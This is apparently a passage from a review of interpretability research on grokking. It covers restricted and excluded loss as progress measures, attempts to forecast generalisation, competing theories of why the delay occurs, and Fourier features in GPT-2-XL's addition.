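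To check that squaring was a fair substitute, the researchers replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions. Squaring and the absolute value both kept accuracy at 100%. Cubing the inputs, or passing them on unchanged, reduced it to about 4%, no better than guessing. This makes sense because ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, and the x part cancels across neurons with evenly spread phases, so only the absolute value contributes to the output. Stander and colleagues' networks had also worked well with the absolute value, although on a different problem.

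These results extend the 2023 account at its weakest point by showing how ordinary neurons can multiply without help from attention. They do not prove that the original transformer's MLP layer works in exactly this way. The network that He and colleagues studied used all 11 of its possible frequencies, whereas the transformer used five of 56 and did some of the multiplication with attention. The 2023 claim of full reverse-engineering was too strong, because Nanda and colleagues had correctly described what their network computed at each step but not how its neurons did the multiplying.

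## What the progress measures showed about grokking

Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network relied on, so they could check how much each earlier checkpoint already depended on them, even without a complete account of the multiplication. They turned this check into two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before an abrupt change in behaviour and are causally linked to it.

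### Restricted and excluded loss

Both measures start from the logits. For each candidate answer c, the network's logits form a grid of 113 rows and 113 columns, with one entry for every pair of a and b. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites the grid as a constant plus a sum of waves, which splits into two parts:

logit_c(a, b) = constant_c + K_c(a, b) + R_c(a, b)

K_c contains the waves at the key frequencies, and R_c contains everything else. Each key frequency w contributes four terms, cos(wa)cos(wb), sin(wa)sin(wb), sin(wa)cos(wb) and cos(wa)sin(wb), which combine to form cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). With five key frequencies, K_c contains 20 of the 12,769 terms.

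- Restricted loss is the network's loss after setting R_c to zero. It is low if the key frequencies are enough to give the right answer.

- Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training pairs after setting K_c to zero. It is high if the network needs the key frequencies to get those pairs right.

Nanda and colleagues did not specify which pairs they used to compute restricted loss. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), which applies both measures to another task, computes restricted loss on unseen data and excluded loss on training data.

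The measures can distinguish memorising from adding because a memorised table of answers would not be expected to favour particular frequencies. If the table were spread evenly over all the terms, removing the 20 that the addition algorithm depends on entirely would take away less than 0.2% of it. Excluded loss has to use the training pairs, where both methods work, because a memorising network does badly on unseen pairs with or without the key frequencies.

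### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues divided the main run into three phases. In the table, test loss is the loss on unseen pairs, and the last row shows how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies.

| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | Flat and still high | Drops suddenly |
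| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Sum of squared weights | Not described | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |
| Concentration on a few frequencies | Changes little | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

In the first phase, the training loss and the excluded loss fall together, so the network is learning its training pairs without using the key frequencies. In the simpler network that He and colleagues studied, the weights grew rapidly during this phase.

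In the second phase, the excluded loss rises although the training loss stays flat. The network still gets the same sums right, but it increasingly relies on the key frequencies. Meanwhile, the restricted loss starts to fall, which means these frequencies alone give better answers. The network is replacing one method with another, and neither the training loss nor the test loss shows this. This phase lasts 8,000 epochs, more than half of the 14,000 in the table.

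The visible jump comes only in the third phase, after the circuit has formed. Weight decay then removes the memorised answers, which are now redundant and had been interfering with the circuit on unseen pairs. Suppose that, for one unseen pair, the circuit gives the right answer a logit of 5, the memorised part gives a wrong answer a logit of 10, and all other answers have a logit of 0. The right answer then has a probability of about 0.7% and a loss of 5.0, slightly worse than guessing. Without the memorised part, its probability would be 57% and its loss 0.56. Keeping only the key frequencies had a similar effect on the real network, improving both loss and accuracy during training.

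The same phases appeared in the four other networks that Nanda and colleagues trained. A two-layer transformer also showed a relatively smooth change in excluded loss before it generalised. In a run without weight decay, the network memorised its training pairs but never generalised, and its excluded loss did not rise. It would have been hard to tell from the test loss alone whether this network was about to generalise.

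Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, found independent support for the cleanup phase. They trained transformers of the same design on addition modulo 97 and counted how many independent directions in each weight matrix they had to keep for the outputs to stay within 10% of their original values. The count fell from between 27 and 53 before the networks generalised to between 8 and 13 afterwards, which fits the removal of a memorised solution. But another measure of the weights' complexity fell fastest about 900 steps after accuracy on unseen pairs had reached 95%. Much of the cleanup therefore happened after the jump in accuracy, and we can't conclude from timing alone that it caused the jump.

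### Would a smoother measure have shown the progress?

The jump might be a product of how researchers measure performance. This objection comes from a debate about emergent abilities, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these abilities seem to appear suddenly only because of how they are scored. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains that a score of the form xⁿ can seem to jump even when x improves steadily, especially if there are few data points. For example, if a model has to get ten tokens right and gets each one right with probability p, its chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰. As p goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, that chance goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Measures that give credit for partial progress, such as the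 loss, can improve smoothly over the same range, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its summary of the argument.

The simplest version of this objection fails for grokking, because switching from accuracy to loss does not remove the jump. Any increase in the probability of the right answer lowers the test loss, yet the loss stays flat throughout circuit formation and then drops suddenly. Smooth scores can also improve without the model getting better at picking the right answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that this can happen with one popular score, which depends partly on how a model divides probability among the wrong options.

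The training loss is also less flat than it looks on a linear scale. In a similar run described in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), it fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002 between memorisation and generalisation, which is easy to see on a logarithmic scale. This decline shows that training had not finished, but it doesn't show that a general solution was forming, because a network can also lower its training loss by becoming more confident in answers it has memorised.

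When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, the loss on each digit of the answer dropped at a different time. One drop was invisible in the average loss because it overlapped with another. Measuring the loss on each digit separately revealed this drop, but it did not reveal gradual progress before the drops.

Restricted and excluded loss are close to behavioural tests, because researchers who know the key frequencies need only the network's logits to compute them. For some tasks, researchers may not need to look inside the network even to find the key frequencies. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, the correct rule is a checkerboard pattern, so the researchers could separate the part of the output that follows the rule from the rest. For modular addition, someone who knew the rule could probably do something similar by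 measuring how far the logits depend only on the sum of a and b.

The objection is partly right, because the outputs did contain evidence of progress. But no general-purpose measure detected it, and Nanda and colleagues knew where to look because they had reverse-engineered the network. Their method would matter more for a task whose solution nobody knew beforehand, although it would also be harder to apply.

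### Why the measures do not give a forecast

The key frequencies come from the finished network and differ from one random starting point to another, so nobody could have computed the main versions of restricted and excluded loss during training. This gives some support to Segerie's complaint that researchers interpreted grokking only after they had seen it.

Nanda and colleagues mention a way around the problem in a footnote. They computed the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and took the highest value at each checkpoint, which gave broadly similar curves. This version does not require the finished network, but it still depends on knowing that networks of this kind add by using waves, which the researchers had learned by analysing finished ones.

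The initial weights may also help identify the key frequencies early, at least in the simpler network that He and colleagues studied. They found that frequencies compete during training, and that a frequency has an advantage if it starts with a larger magnitude and if its input and output waves start closer to the right alignment. After a slow start, the winning frequency grows exponentially.

Even if researchers knew the frequencies, they still could not predict when the jump would come. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general notion of a critical point at which a network is about to generalise. All five of their main networks finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. The analysis also took much manual work and produced measures for only one task, so they thought larger models would need automated or task-independent methods.

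### Hidden progress without a circuit

The sum of squared weights is the simplest alternative measure, since anyone can calculate it without knowing how the network adds. It falls smoothly during circuit formation, while the loss curves are flat. This shows that the network is still changing, but smaller weights do not necessarily mean that it is learning a general rule.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues introduced the idea of a hidden progress measure in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). They trained several kinds of network on the sparse parity problem, in which the input is a string of n bits and the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of k secret bits are set. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of secret bits. Guessing two of the three correctly gives no advantage, because the parity of a wrong set is uncorrelated with the answer. Most of the networks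 performed no better than chance for a long time and then improved rapidly.

This pattern could mean that training searches at random until it gets lucky. But in a million runs, no network succeeded near the start, as some should have under random search. Runs that started from the same weights but saw different examples also took similar amounts of time. Barak and colleagues concluded that the networks were making steady progress, and explained how with a mathematical analysis of the training signal. On average, the signal for a secret bit differs slightly in strength from the signal for an irrelevant one. For a single simple neuron, the difference is roughly

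n^(−(k−1)/2)

With 50 bits, three of them secret, this difference is about 1/50, ignoring constant factors. Such a small difference has almost no immediate effect on the loss, but training gradually amplifies it. Barak and colleagues also proved that an idealised network's error rate stays at or above 49% for nearly all of training, compared with 50% for guessing.

Their simplest progress measure was the largest change in any weight since the start of training:

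ρ_t = max_i |w_i(t) − w_i(0)|

This number grew gradually during the plateau and distinguished networks learning the parity from networks training on noise. It requires no analysis of a finished network, but it does not identify what the network is learning. The reason to expect it to work also came from a theory of this particular problem. In the main experiments, the networks received new examples at every step, so memorisation did not cause the plateau. Grokking appeared when the researchers limited the number of examples.

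Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked for a measure that would not depend on the task. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 250 neurons on addition modulo 97 and sorted the neurons into ten groups with similar activity. They then searched every combination of groups for redundancy, meaning information that several groups share, and synergy, meaning information that is available only from several groups together. Their measure for n variables Z_1, …, Z_n, known together as Z, was

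Ω = (n − 2) H(Z) + Σ_j [ H(Z_j) − H(Z without Z_j) ]

H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. Three copies of one coin flip give Ω = +1, because they are redundant. Two separate coin flips and a third variable recording whether they match give Ω = −1, because knowing one variable doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third.

Networks that later generalised had a small peak in synergy early in training. When Clauw and colleagues raised weight decay to 10 or 50, the networks did not generalise and their synergy was lower. An early peak may therefore help predict generalisation, but the evidence is limited, as the researchers trained only five networks for each setting and said that statistical tests were still needed. They also trained the most synergistic neurons on their own to test whether they were responsible for generalisation. In the settings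 where synergy was strongest, the remaining neurons did not do much worse. The method would be difficult to apply to larger networks because it relies on sorting neurons into a handful of groups.

Other internal signals change during the plateau. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports that the curvature of the loss in directions away from the training path rises by a factor of 10 to 1,000, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) fits a simple new output layer to the network's hidden features, using only the training pairs, and tests it on the unseen ones. This shows whether the features already support the general rule, even if the network's own output layer does not yet use them.

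### Forecasts from the loss curve

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, tried to forecast grokking without looking inside the network. They had noticed that the training loss oscillates in networks that later generalise. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and measured the strength of the oscillations over the first 400 steps by filtering out slow trends and adding up the energy of the remaining waves. They compared this measure with accuracy on unseen pairs at step 10,000. In one of their runs, the network fitted its training pairs within 300 steps and generalised after about 7,000, so a reliable early signal would save a lot of computation.

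The evidence is mainly that two heat maps, one of early oscillations and one of final accuracy, look similar. Notsawo and colleagues do not give a threshold for predicting grokking or report how often such a prediction would be right. High learning rates also produced oscillations that did not lead to generalisation. The researchers counted every network that generalised as a case of grokking, even if there was no long delay, so the signal may identify settings that train well instead of anything specific to grokking. The signal also predicts only whether a network will generalise. To estimate when, they fitted a separate curve to earlier runs, relating the time needed to the share of pairs used for training.

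*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) set a more demanding test. It scored forecasts on 466 grokking runs, with Notsawo and colleagues' oscillation measure as a baseline. A forecaster could raise one alarm per run, and its score was the number of steps between the alarm and generalisation. It could raise false alarms in at most 5% of the runs that never generalised.

On networks that classified images of handwritten digits, a combination of signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay. The weight norm also gave useful warning when the training method stayed the same. But its median warning fell to zero when Howe tested it on runs in which interventions held the norm at values where networks would not normally generalise. Generalisation therefore did not have to follow the norm.

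On the arithmetic task, no forecaster stayed within the limit on false alarms. Some networks that never generalised showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before their jump. Internal measures in general have this problem, because a network can contain the right structure and still give wrong answers. Nanda and colleagues' main run was in that state for thousands of epochs before it generalised.

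### What the circuit-based measures add

The task-independent measures can detect that a network is changing, and some are easier to compute. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), which proposes such measures for sparse parity, modular addition and other group problems, acknowledges that they are harder to interpret than measures based on the learned algorithm. A falling weight norm or rising curvature would fit an account in which a general solution grows during the plateau, but also one in which the network merely simplifies its memorised solution and discovers the rule at the jump. Restricted loss counts against the second account because the part of the network's output that does the adding was already improving before the jump.

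Excluded loss adds a causal test by measuring how much the network's answers depend on the key frequencies at each checkpoint. Measuring structure without one can be misleading. Mehendale and Chopra tracked how periodic the hidden neurons in a small network were, a reasonable sign of an algorithm based on waves. Periodicity rose before the network generalised, but it also rose in every network that never generalised. Excluded loss did better in the run without weight decay, where it correctly showed no circuit forming, but one run is far too few to estimate how often it would wrongly indicate a circuit.

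## Competing explanations of why grokking happens

Restricted and excluded loss show that a network builds its addition circuit while its loss on unseen pairs is still flat. They do not explain why training produces a general solution when a memorised one already fits the data, or why this takes so long. Since 2022, researchers have proposed several answers, some based on the circuit and others on theory or simple experiments with whole networks.

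### Orderly representations

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022), the first detailed account, appeared eight months before the circuit result and attributed generalisation to a network's embeddings of its inputs. Liu and colleagues mainly studied a toy network that does ordinary addition. It adds the embeddings of the two numbers, E_a + E_b, and an MLP turns the sum into an answer.

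Suppose the training data include 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. If the embeddings satisfy E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8, the MLP receives the same input for both sums, so a network that has learned that 6 + 8 is 14 will also answer 14 for 5 + 9. Liu and colleagues used such equalities in a trained network's embeddings to predict its accuracy, and the predictions agreed well with the measured values.

When two training sums have the same answer, training tends to bring their totals together. The researchers modelled this as if training did nothing except reduce the remaining mismatches:

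effective loss = average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² ÷ Σ_k |E_k|²

The average is over all pairs of training sums, i + j and m + n, that have the same answer. With enough training sums, every mismatch disappears only if the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, which lets the network add any two numbers. For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicted that this requires at least about 40% of the possible sums. The time real networks took to form an orderly arrangement rose sharply near the same point.

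This explains why generalisation needs a minimum amount of data and slows down close to that minimum, as Power and colleagues had found. It does not explain why memorising comes first. Liu and colleagues varied the learning rates and weight decay, and found that grokking occurred between settings that led to prompt generalisation and settings that led only to memorisation. They concluded that better settings could remove the delay before generalisation.

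### Weights that start too large

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) proposed a cause that does not depend on arithmetic. Liu and colleagues trained networks with the weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) fixed at various values. Plotted against the norm, the training loss formed an L, high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones. The test loss formed a U, with its lowest point at an intermediate norm.

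A network that starts with a large norm therefore finds a nearby solution that fits the training data but does not generalise. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until they reach the intermediate range. If the norm starts at w_0 and has to fall to w_c, and weight decay of strength γ shrinks it exponentially, then

time to generalise ≈ ln(w_0 / w_c) / γ

Halving the weight decay should double the delay. In the modular-addition transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used, this relationship held across roughly two orders of magnitude.

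The researchers also created grokking in a network that recognises handwritten digits by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarging the initial weights. They produced weaker versions with film reviews and with the properties of molecules. They removed grokking from the modular-addition transformer by starting with smaller weights and holding their norm constant, after which accuracy on seen and unseen pairs rose almost together. These interventions are better evidence that the norm affects grokking than the correlation between a falling norm and generalisation, but they do not show how it does so.

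Arithmetic tasks show grokking even with normal initial weights, which Liu and colleagues explained in terms of embeddings. The MLP in their toy network has to distinguish about p² cases when the embeddings are random but only about p when they are orderly, where p is the number of possible inputs. Distinguishing more cases requires larger weights, so an initial norm that suits random embeddings is too large for orderly ones. Digit recognition depends much less on finding a new representation, because the raw images are already quite a good one.

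### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offered a reason for weight decay to favour the general solution. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. A network that already gets every training pair right can still lower its prediction loss by making the right logits larger, but this normally requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises:

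total loss = prediction loss + γ × ½ × (weight norm)²

If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the first and weakening the second. Generalisation comes late because the general circuit takes longer to learn.

Varma and colleagues first checked this reasoning in a simulation with two lookup tables. One table gave the right answer for every input, the other only for the training inputs, and training could change only the strength of each. Grokking appeared when the general table needed smaller weights than the other but was slower to learn. When the general table needed larger weights, it never took over, and when the two tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay.

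The amount of training data should determine which circuit is more efficient. The memorising circuit has to store each new example, while the general circuit already handles it. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient, and below it weight decay should favour the memorising circuit.

Varma and colleagues tested the claim that memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while the efficiency of the general addition circuit stays the same. They trained networks on random answers so that the networks could only memorise. These networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits when they had more pairs to learn, but networks that used the addition circuit did not.

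The second prediction was "ungrokking". The researchers trained a network on all 12,769 pairs until it was perfect, then continued training it on a small subset of them. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell almost to zero. The drop happened over a narrow range of subset sizes. The researchers had only removed examples, whereas neural networks often forget old material because they train on something new. As the theory also predicted, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy, because weight decay penalises both circuits in the same way. Ungrokking also occurred in many of the nine other tasks they tried.

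The third was "semi-grokking", a delayed rise to intermediate accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. The theory allowed this but did not strictly require it. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, about half as many as Nanda and colleagues used. At least six ended with clear semi-grokking, and one reached 83% accuracy. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising completely. This is weaker evidence than ungrokking, because few runs showed it and the researchers suspected many of the unfinished ones would have generalised fully with more training.

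The critical size is also less definite than the theory suggests. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached roughly 70% accuracy, but networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 pairs. If efficiency alone determined which circuit a network uses, both should need the same number of pairs. Varma and colleagues accepted that a single critical size is an oversimplification, since a network's starting point affects which circuits training finds.

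### Did these predictions need the addition circuit?

Circuit efficiency is the best candidate for an idea from circuit research that led to new predictions about grokking that were then confirmed. Varma and colleagues cited the 2023 work as evidence that a general circuit exists and keeps growing long after the network has memorised its training pairs. They also split each network's logits into a part made of the waves the addition algorithm uses and a remainder, which they attributed to memorising. They wrote that watching the two parts develop was very useful in forming their theory. When they measured the efficiency of the general circuit, they used the same split to check that over 95% of a network's output came from the waves.

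However, the theory requires only that two solutions fit the training data, a general one and one that requires larger weights as the data grow. It would be the same if the network added by some other method. The lookup tables in the simulation contain no waves, and ungrokking and semi-grokking can be observed from accuracy alone. Part of the idea also predates the circuit result. According to *Omnigrok*, Rohin Shah, who later worked on the efficiency theory, suggested in a 2021 newsletter that general solutions reach a lower loss than memorised ones and that training therefore favours them.

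Varma and colleagues' predictions did not depend on the details of the addition algorithm. The broader finding that a general mechanism grows alongside a memorised one was more useful. It gave them evidence that the network could be treated as two circuits, each with its own efficiency, so they did not have to assume this.

### From lazy to rich learning

Varma and colleagues left open why the general circuit is slower to learn. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, suggested an answer a month later. In "lazy" training, a network's outputs change a lot while its internal features hardly change. It then behaves approximately like this:

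f(w, x) ≈ f(w_0, x) + ∇f(w_0, x) · (w − w_0)

Here f is the output for input x, w_0 and w are the lists of initial and current weights, and ∇f gives the output's sensitivity to each weight. Since these sensitivities stay at their initial values, the network can only recombine the features it started with, which may be enough to fit the training data. In "rich" training, the features change, and Kumar and colleagues proposed that grokking happens when this change begins late.

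In one task used to study grokking, the answer is half the square of a weighted sum of D input numbers. To generalise, a lazy network, whose features barely change, needs a number of examples roughly proportional to D², while a network that learns features needs a number roughly proportional to D. For 100 inputs, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 examples compared with 100. With a number in between, a network that starts out lazy can fit its training examples but do badly on new ones until its features change.

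To test the idea, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a number α. When α is large, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data, so the features stay nearly fixed for longer, which is called lazy training. The larger α was, the longer the network took to generalise after fitting the training data. Setting α to 0.15 eliminated grokking in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Lowering α also eliminated it in the digit-recognition network from *Omnigrok*, without any change to the initial weight norm. Kumar and colleagues concluded that large initial weights cause grokking because they make training lazier. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple linear models first, goes further and treats grokking as a special case of poor initialisation.

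Other researchers have tried to prove that such a shift must occur. According to Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Lyu and colleagues proved that early and late training favour different solutions in networks with weight decay, provided that scaling all the weights together scales the output by a fixed power. Pracher and colleagues themselves asked what drives the features to change once a network has fitted its training data. Their answer was that weight decay always pulls the outputs slightly away from their targets. For one pattern in the answers of a two-layer network, and with γ suitably scaled,

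share of the pattern still missing = 2γ / (Λ + 2γ)

where Λ measures how easily the network's current features can change its output along that pattern. If Λ is 198 times γ, only 1% is missing, but if Λ is twice γ, half is missing. The remaining error keeps training active, and under the theory's assumptions it strengthens the features that are still weak.

The theory predicts that the time to generalise is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, and that very strong weight decay prevents generalisation. Pracher and colleagues tested this on a grid of 7,560 small networks learning addition modulo 23, and the results followed the predicted pattern. A grid of 1,890 transformers, which the theory does not strictly cover, behaved similarly.

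The timing of grokking cannot show which explanation is right, because ridge regression, a simple statistical method whose features never change, has the same relationship between delay, learning rate and weight decay. This also weakens the timing evidence in *Omnigrok*. Pracher and colleagues therefore measured the features directly in a network learning addition modulo 97. Wave patterns kept strengthening between 3,000 and 20,000 updates, although accuracy on the training pairs was flat for much of that time.

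In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) pointed out that no existing theory could account for grokking in Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that make predictions from similarities between examples. Pracher and colleagues cite such cases as evidence that delayed generalisation does not require features to evolve. A theory that correctly explains grokking in a transformer may therefore not explain grokking in general.

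### Is weight decay necessary?

Grokking can happen without either weight decay or a falling weight norm, although weight decay is central to the explanations based on *Omnigrok* and circuit efficiency. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay never generalised. But Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 90% of the pairs for addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it generalised after a delay while its weight norm rose. The delayed improvement on molecules in *Omnigrok* also occurred without weight decay, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that training has some other tendency to favour general solutions.

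Varma and colleagues make a similar argument. They acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because grokking can happen without weight decay, but suggest that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits. Weight decay would add to this effect, which would explain why grokking is usually slower without it. This is plausible, but the theory is harder to refute because the second effect is unspecified.

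The experiment by Kumar and colleagues refutes the claim that grokking always needs weight decay, but it does not directly test circuit efficiency. Varma and colleagues developed that theory for the usual classification loss, −ln p, which always falls as the logit for the right answer grows. Kumar and colleagues used squared error, which rises as an output moves past its target. The efficiency argument could therefore still be right about networks trained with the usual loss.

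Numerical errors may explain why weight decay so often seems essential to grokking. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace these errors to the softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities. As a network becomes more confident, the correct answer's probability gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. With 113 possible answers and standard 32-bit numbers, this happens once the correct answer's logit is about 22 higher than all the others. The loss then rounds to zero, and learning can stop before the network has generalised. On this view, weight decay helps by keeping the logits small.

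The researchers tested this by replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x is at least 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x is negative

With this version, called StableMax, networks could grok without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues also traced the delay to the part of each update that only scales up the existing weights, which raises the network's confidence without changing its answers. They proved that the rest of the update still lowers the loss, and networks trained using only that part generalised quickly.

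This account explains well why learning stalls, but not what makes the general solution preferable. It also does not apply to the network that Kumar and colleagues trained with squared error, because that loss does not use a softmax.

The most defensible conclusion is that weight decay speeds up or triggers grokking in many networks. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes weight decay this way and notes that grokking tends to come later and be less sharp without it. The role of the weight norm itself is less certain. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) accepts that the norm is widely correlated with grokking but calls the causal relationship unclear.

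### Why training finds waves

Two theories from 2026 address a question that the circuit result raised: why training settles on waves, and on particular frequencies. He and colleagues had found that the winning frequencies tend to start out large and well aligned. Their theory explains this as a competition inside each neuron. At first, a neuron's input and output weights contain a little of every frequency. For one of these frequencies, let φ be the starting angle of the input wave and ψ that of the output wave. The misalignment is

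D = 2φ − ψ

The cosine of D governs how fast the wave grows, and the sine of D governs how fast the misalignment shrinks. If the initial weights are small, the frequencies barely affect one another. Each frequency's amplitude grows faster as it gets larger, so a small early advantage becomes decisive. He et al. proved this for neurons that square their inputs.

Another network that He and colleagues followed was trained on three quarters of the pairs. It first memorised pairs that appeared in the training set in both orders, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, while its accuracy on pairs that appeared in only one order fell to zero. It memorised those pairs later. The memorised solution was already a distorted mixture of waves, and weight decay gradually removed the weaker frequencies. This differs from the efficiency theory, which describes two separate circuits, although the experiment used a much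 smaller task and a network without attention.

Earlier work had found waves in trained networks, so He and colleagues analysed the weights as waves from the outset. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, instead derived the waves from the training data. For each first number x, they made a table of how often each second number y occurs with each answer z. The answer z is always x places after y on the circle of numbers, so if the data include every pair, the table for x shifts every number by x places.

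Shifts give the same result in any order, so their matrices share a set of eigenvectors. If shifting a list of p numbers one place around a circle multiplies the list by some number ω, then each entry is ω times its neighbour. After p shifts the list is back where it started, so ω^p = 1. These eigenvectors are therefore waves that fit around the circle a whole number of times.

When the weights are small, these tables largely determine how training changes them, so each frequency develops almost independently. If u, v and w are the strengths of one frequency in a neuron's weights for the first number, the second number and the answer, then, leaving out their angles,

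rate of change of u ≈ C v w − γ u

where C is a constant, and v and w follow similar equations. The product v w is tiny at first, so weight decay eliminates neurons that start with an unfavourable combination. In the experiments, most neurons shrank to almost nothing, while the few that grew each concentrated on one frequency.

Wang and colleagues also assigned random answers to a tenth of their training pairs. Without weight decay, the network learned all the training answers, right and wrong, but got none of the unseen pairs right. With weight decay (γ) at 0.0001, it generalised but also memorised the wrong answers. At 0.0005 it generalised without memorising them, and at 0.001 it failed to learn. The wrong answers may explain why this network behaved differently from the one Kumar and colleagues trained, but the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

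The derivation applies to small weights early in training, so it is better at explaining which structure forms than how long grokking takes. But it does not require a fully trained network. Wang and colleagues also applied it to XOR, an operation that compares numbers bit by bit, and observed the predicted frequency.

### What the circuit result contributed

| Account | Role of the 2023 circuit result |
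|---|---|
| Orderly embeddings (Liu and colleagues) | None, because it came earlier |
| Weight norm (Liu and colleagues, *Omnigrok*) | None, although it used the same transformer for tests |
| Circuit efficiency (Varma and colleagues) | A check, and a help in forming the theory |
| Lazy to rich learning (Kumar and colleagues; Lyu and colleagues) | None, although Kumar and colleagues tested the same transformer |
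| Error left by weight decay (Pracher and colleagues) | A check, because the symmetry of addition already supplies the waves |
| Rounding in the softmax (Prieto and colleagues) | None |
| Competition between frequencies (He and colleagues) | Essential, as the starting point |
| Statistics of the training data (Wang and colleagues) | A check on what the theory derives |

Most of what we know about the delay therefore comes from theory and from experiments that changed a whole network's weights, outputs or data. Researchers could lengthen or remove the delay without knowing how the network adds. The circuit result mainly helped explain what forms during the delay, and it gave later theorists a precise structure to account for.

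Several of the explanations are compatible. Efficiency could determine which solution the network ends up with, lazy training could delay that solution, and rounding errors could prevent it. The circuit-based measures could help test such a combination. For example, if lowering α removes grokking because features change sooner, restricted loss should also begin to fall sooner.

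## From modular addition to language models and safety practice

Casper objected that modular addition is unlike the problems engineers use neural networks to solve. The 2023 result would matter more if language models added in a similar way, if measures like restricted loss worked on other tasks, or if developers could use such measures to notice dangerous abilities as they form.

### Waves in a language model's arithmetic

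Language models mostly do ordinary addition, where totals don't wrap around to zero, but part of ordinary addition is modular. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, added modulo 10, and whether the sum is even or odd depends on addition modulo 2. Zhou, Fu and colleagues found in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) that a language model uses waves for these parts. They gave GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, extra training on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly.

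The researchers converted each layer's output directly into scores for every possible answer and split the scores into waves, much as Nanda and colleagues had done with their network's logits. A few fast waves stood out, with peaks about 2, 2.5, 5 or 10 numbers apart. For 15 + 93, a wave with a period of 2 favours all even answers, and one with a period of 10 favours answers ending in 8. Slow waves favour numbers near 108. The five largest waves together identify the answer, though no single wave does.

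Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model depended on these waves by removing either the slow ones or the fast ones (periods of about 10 or less) from the outputs of different layers. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| Fast | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

The model also made the expected kinds of mistakes. It got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100 when slow waves were removed from the MLP layers. Its answers were off by less than 6 when fast waves were removed from the attention layers.

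GPT-2-XL already had the waves in its embeddings of number tokens, which it had learned from ordinary text, whereas the modular-addition network learned them from the sums. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture as GPT-2-XL on the sums alone, from random weights, it developed no waves and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small, a smaller version, reached only 54.0% when trained this way, but it reached 100% in all five runs when it used number embeddings from a pre-trained model, held fixed during training.

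*Convergent Evolution* (2026) offers a reason why training on sums does not always produce waves. If a model writes its answer as several tokens of up to three digits each, it must compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, and it develops circular representations. If the whole answer fits in one token, as it did for GPT-2-XL, several strategies work, and the optimiser affects which representation the model learns.

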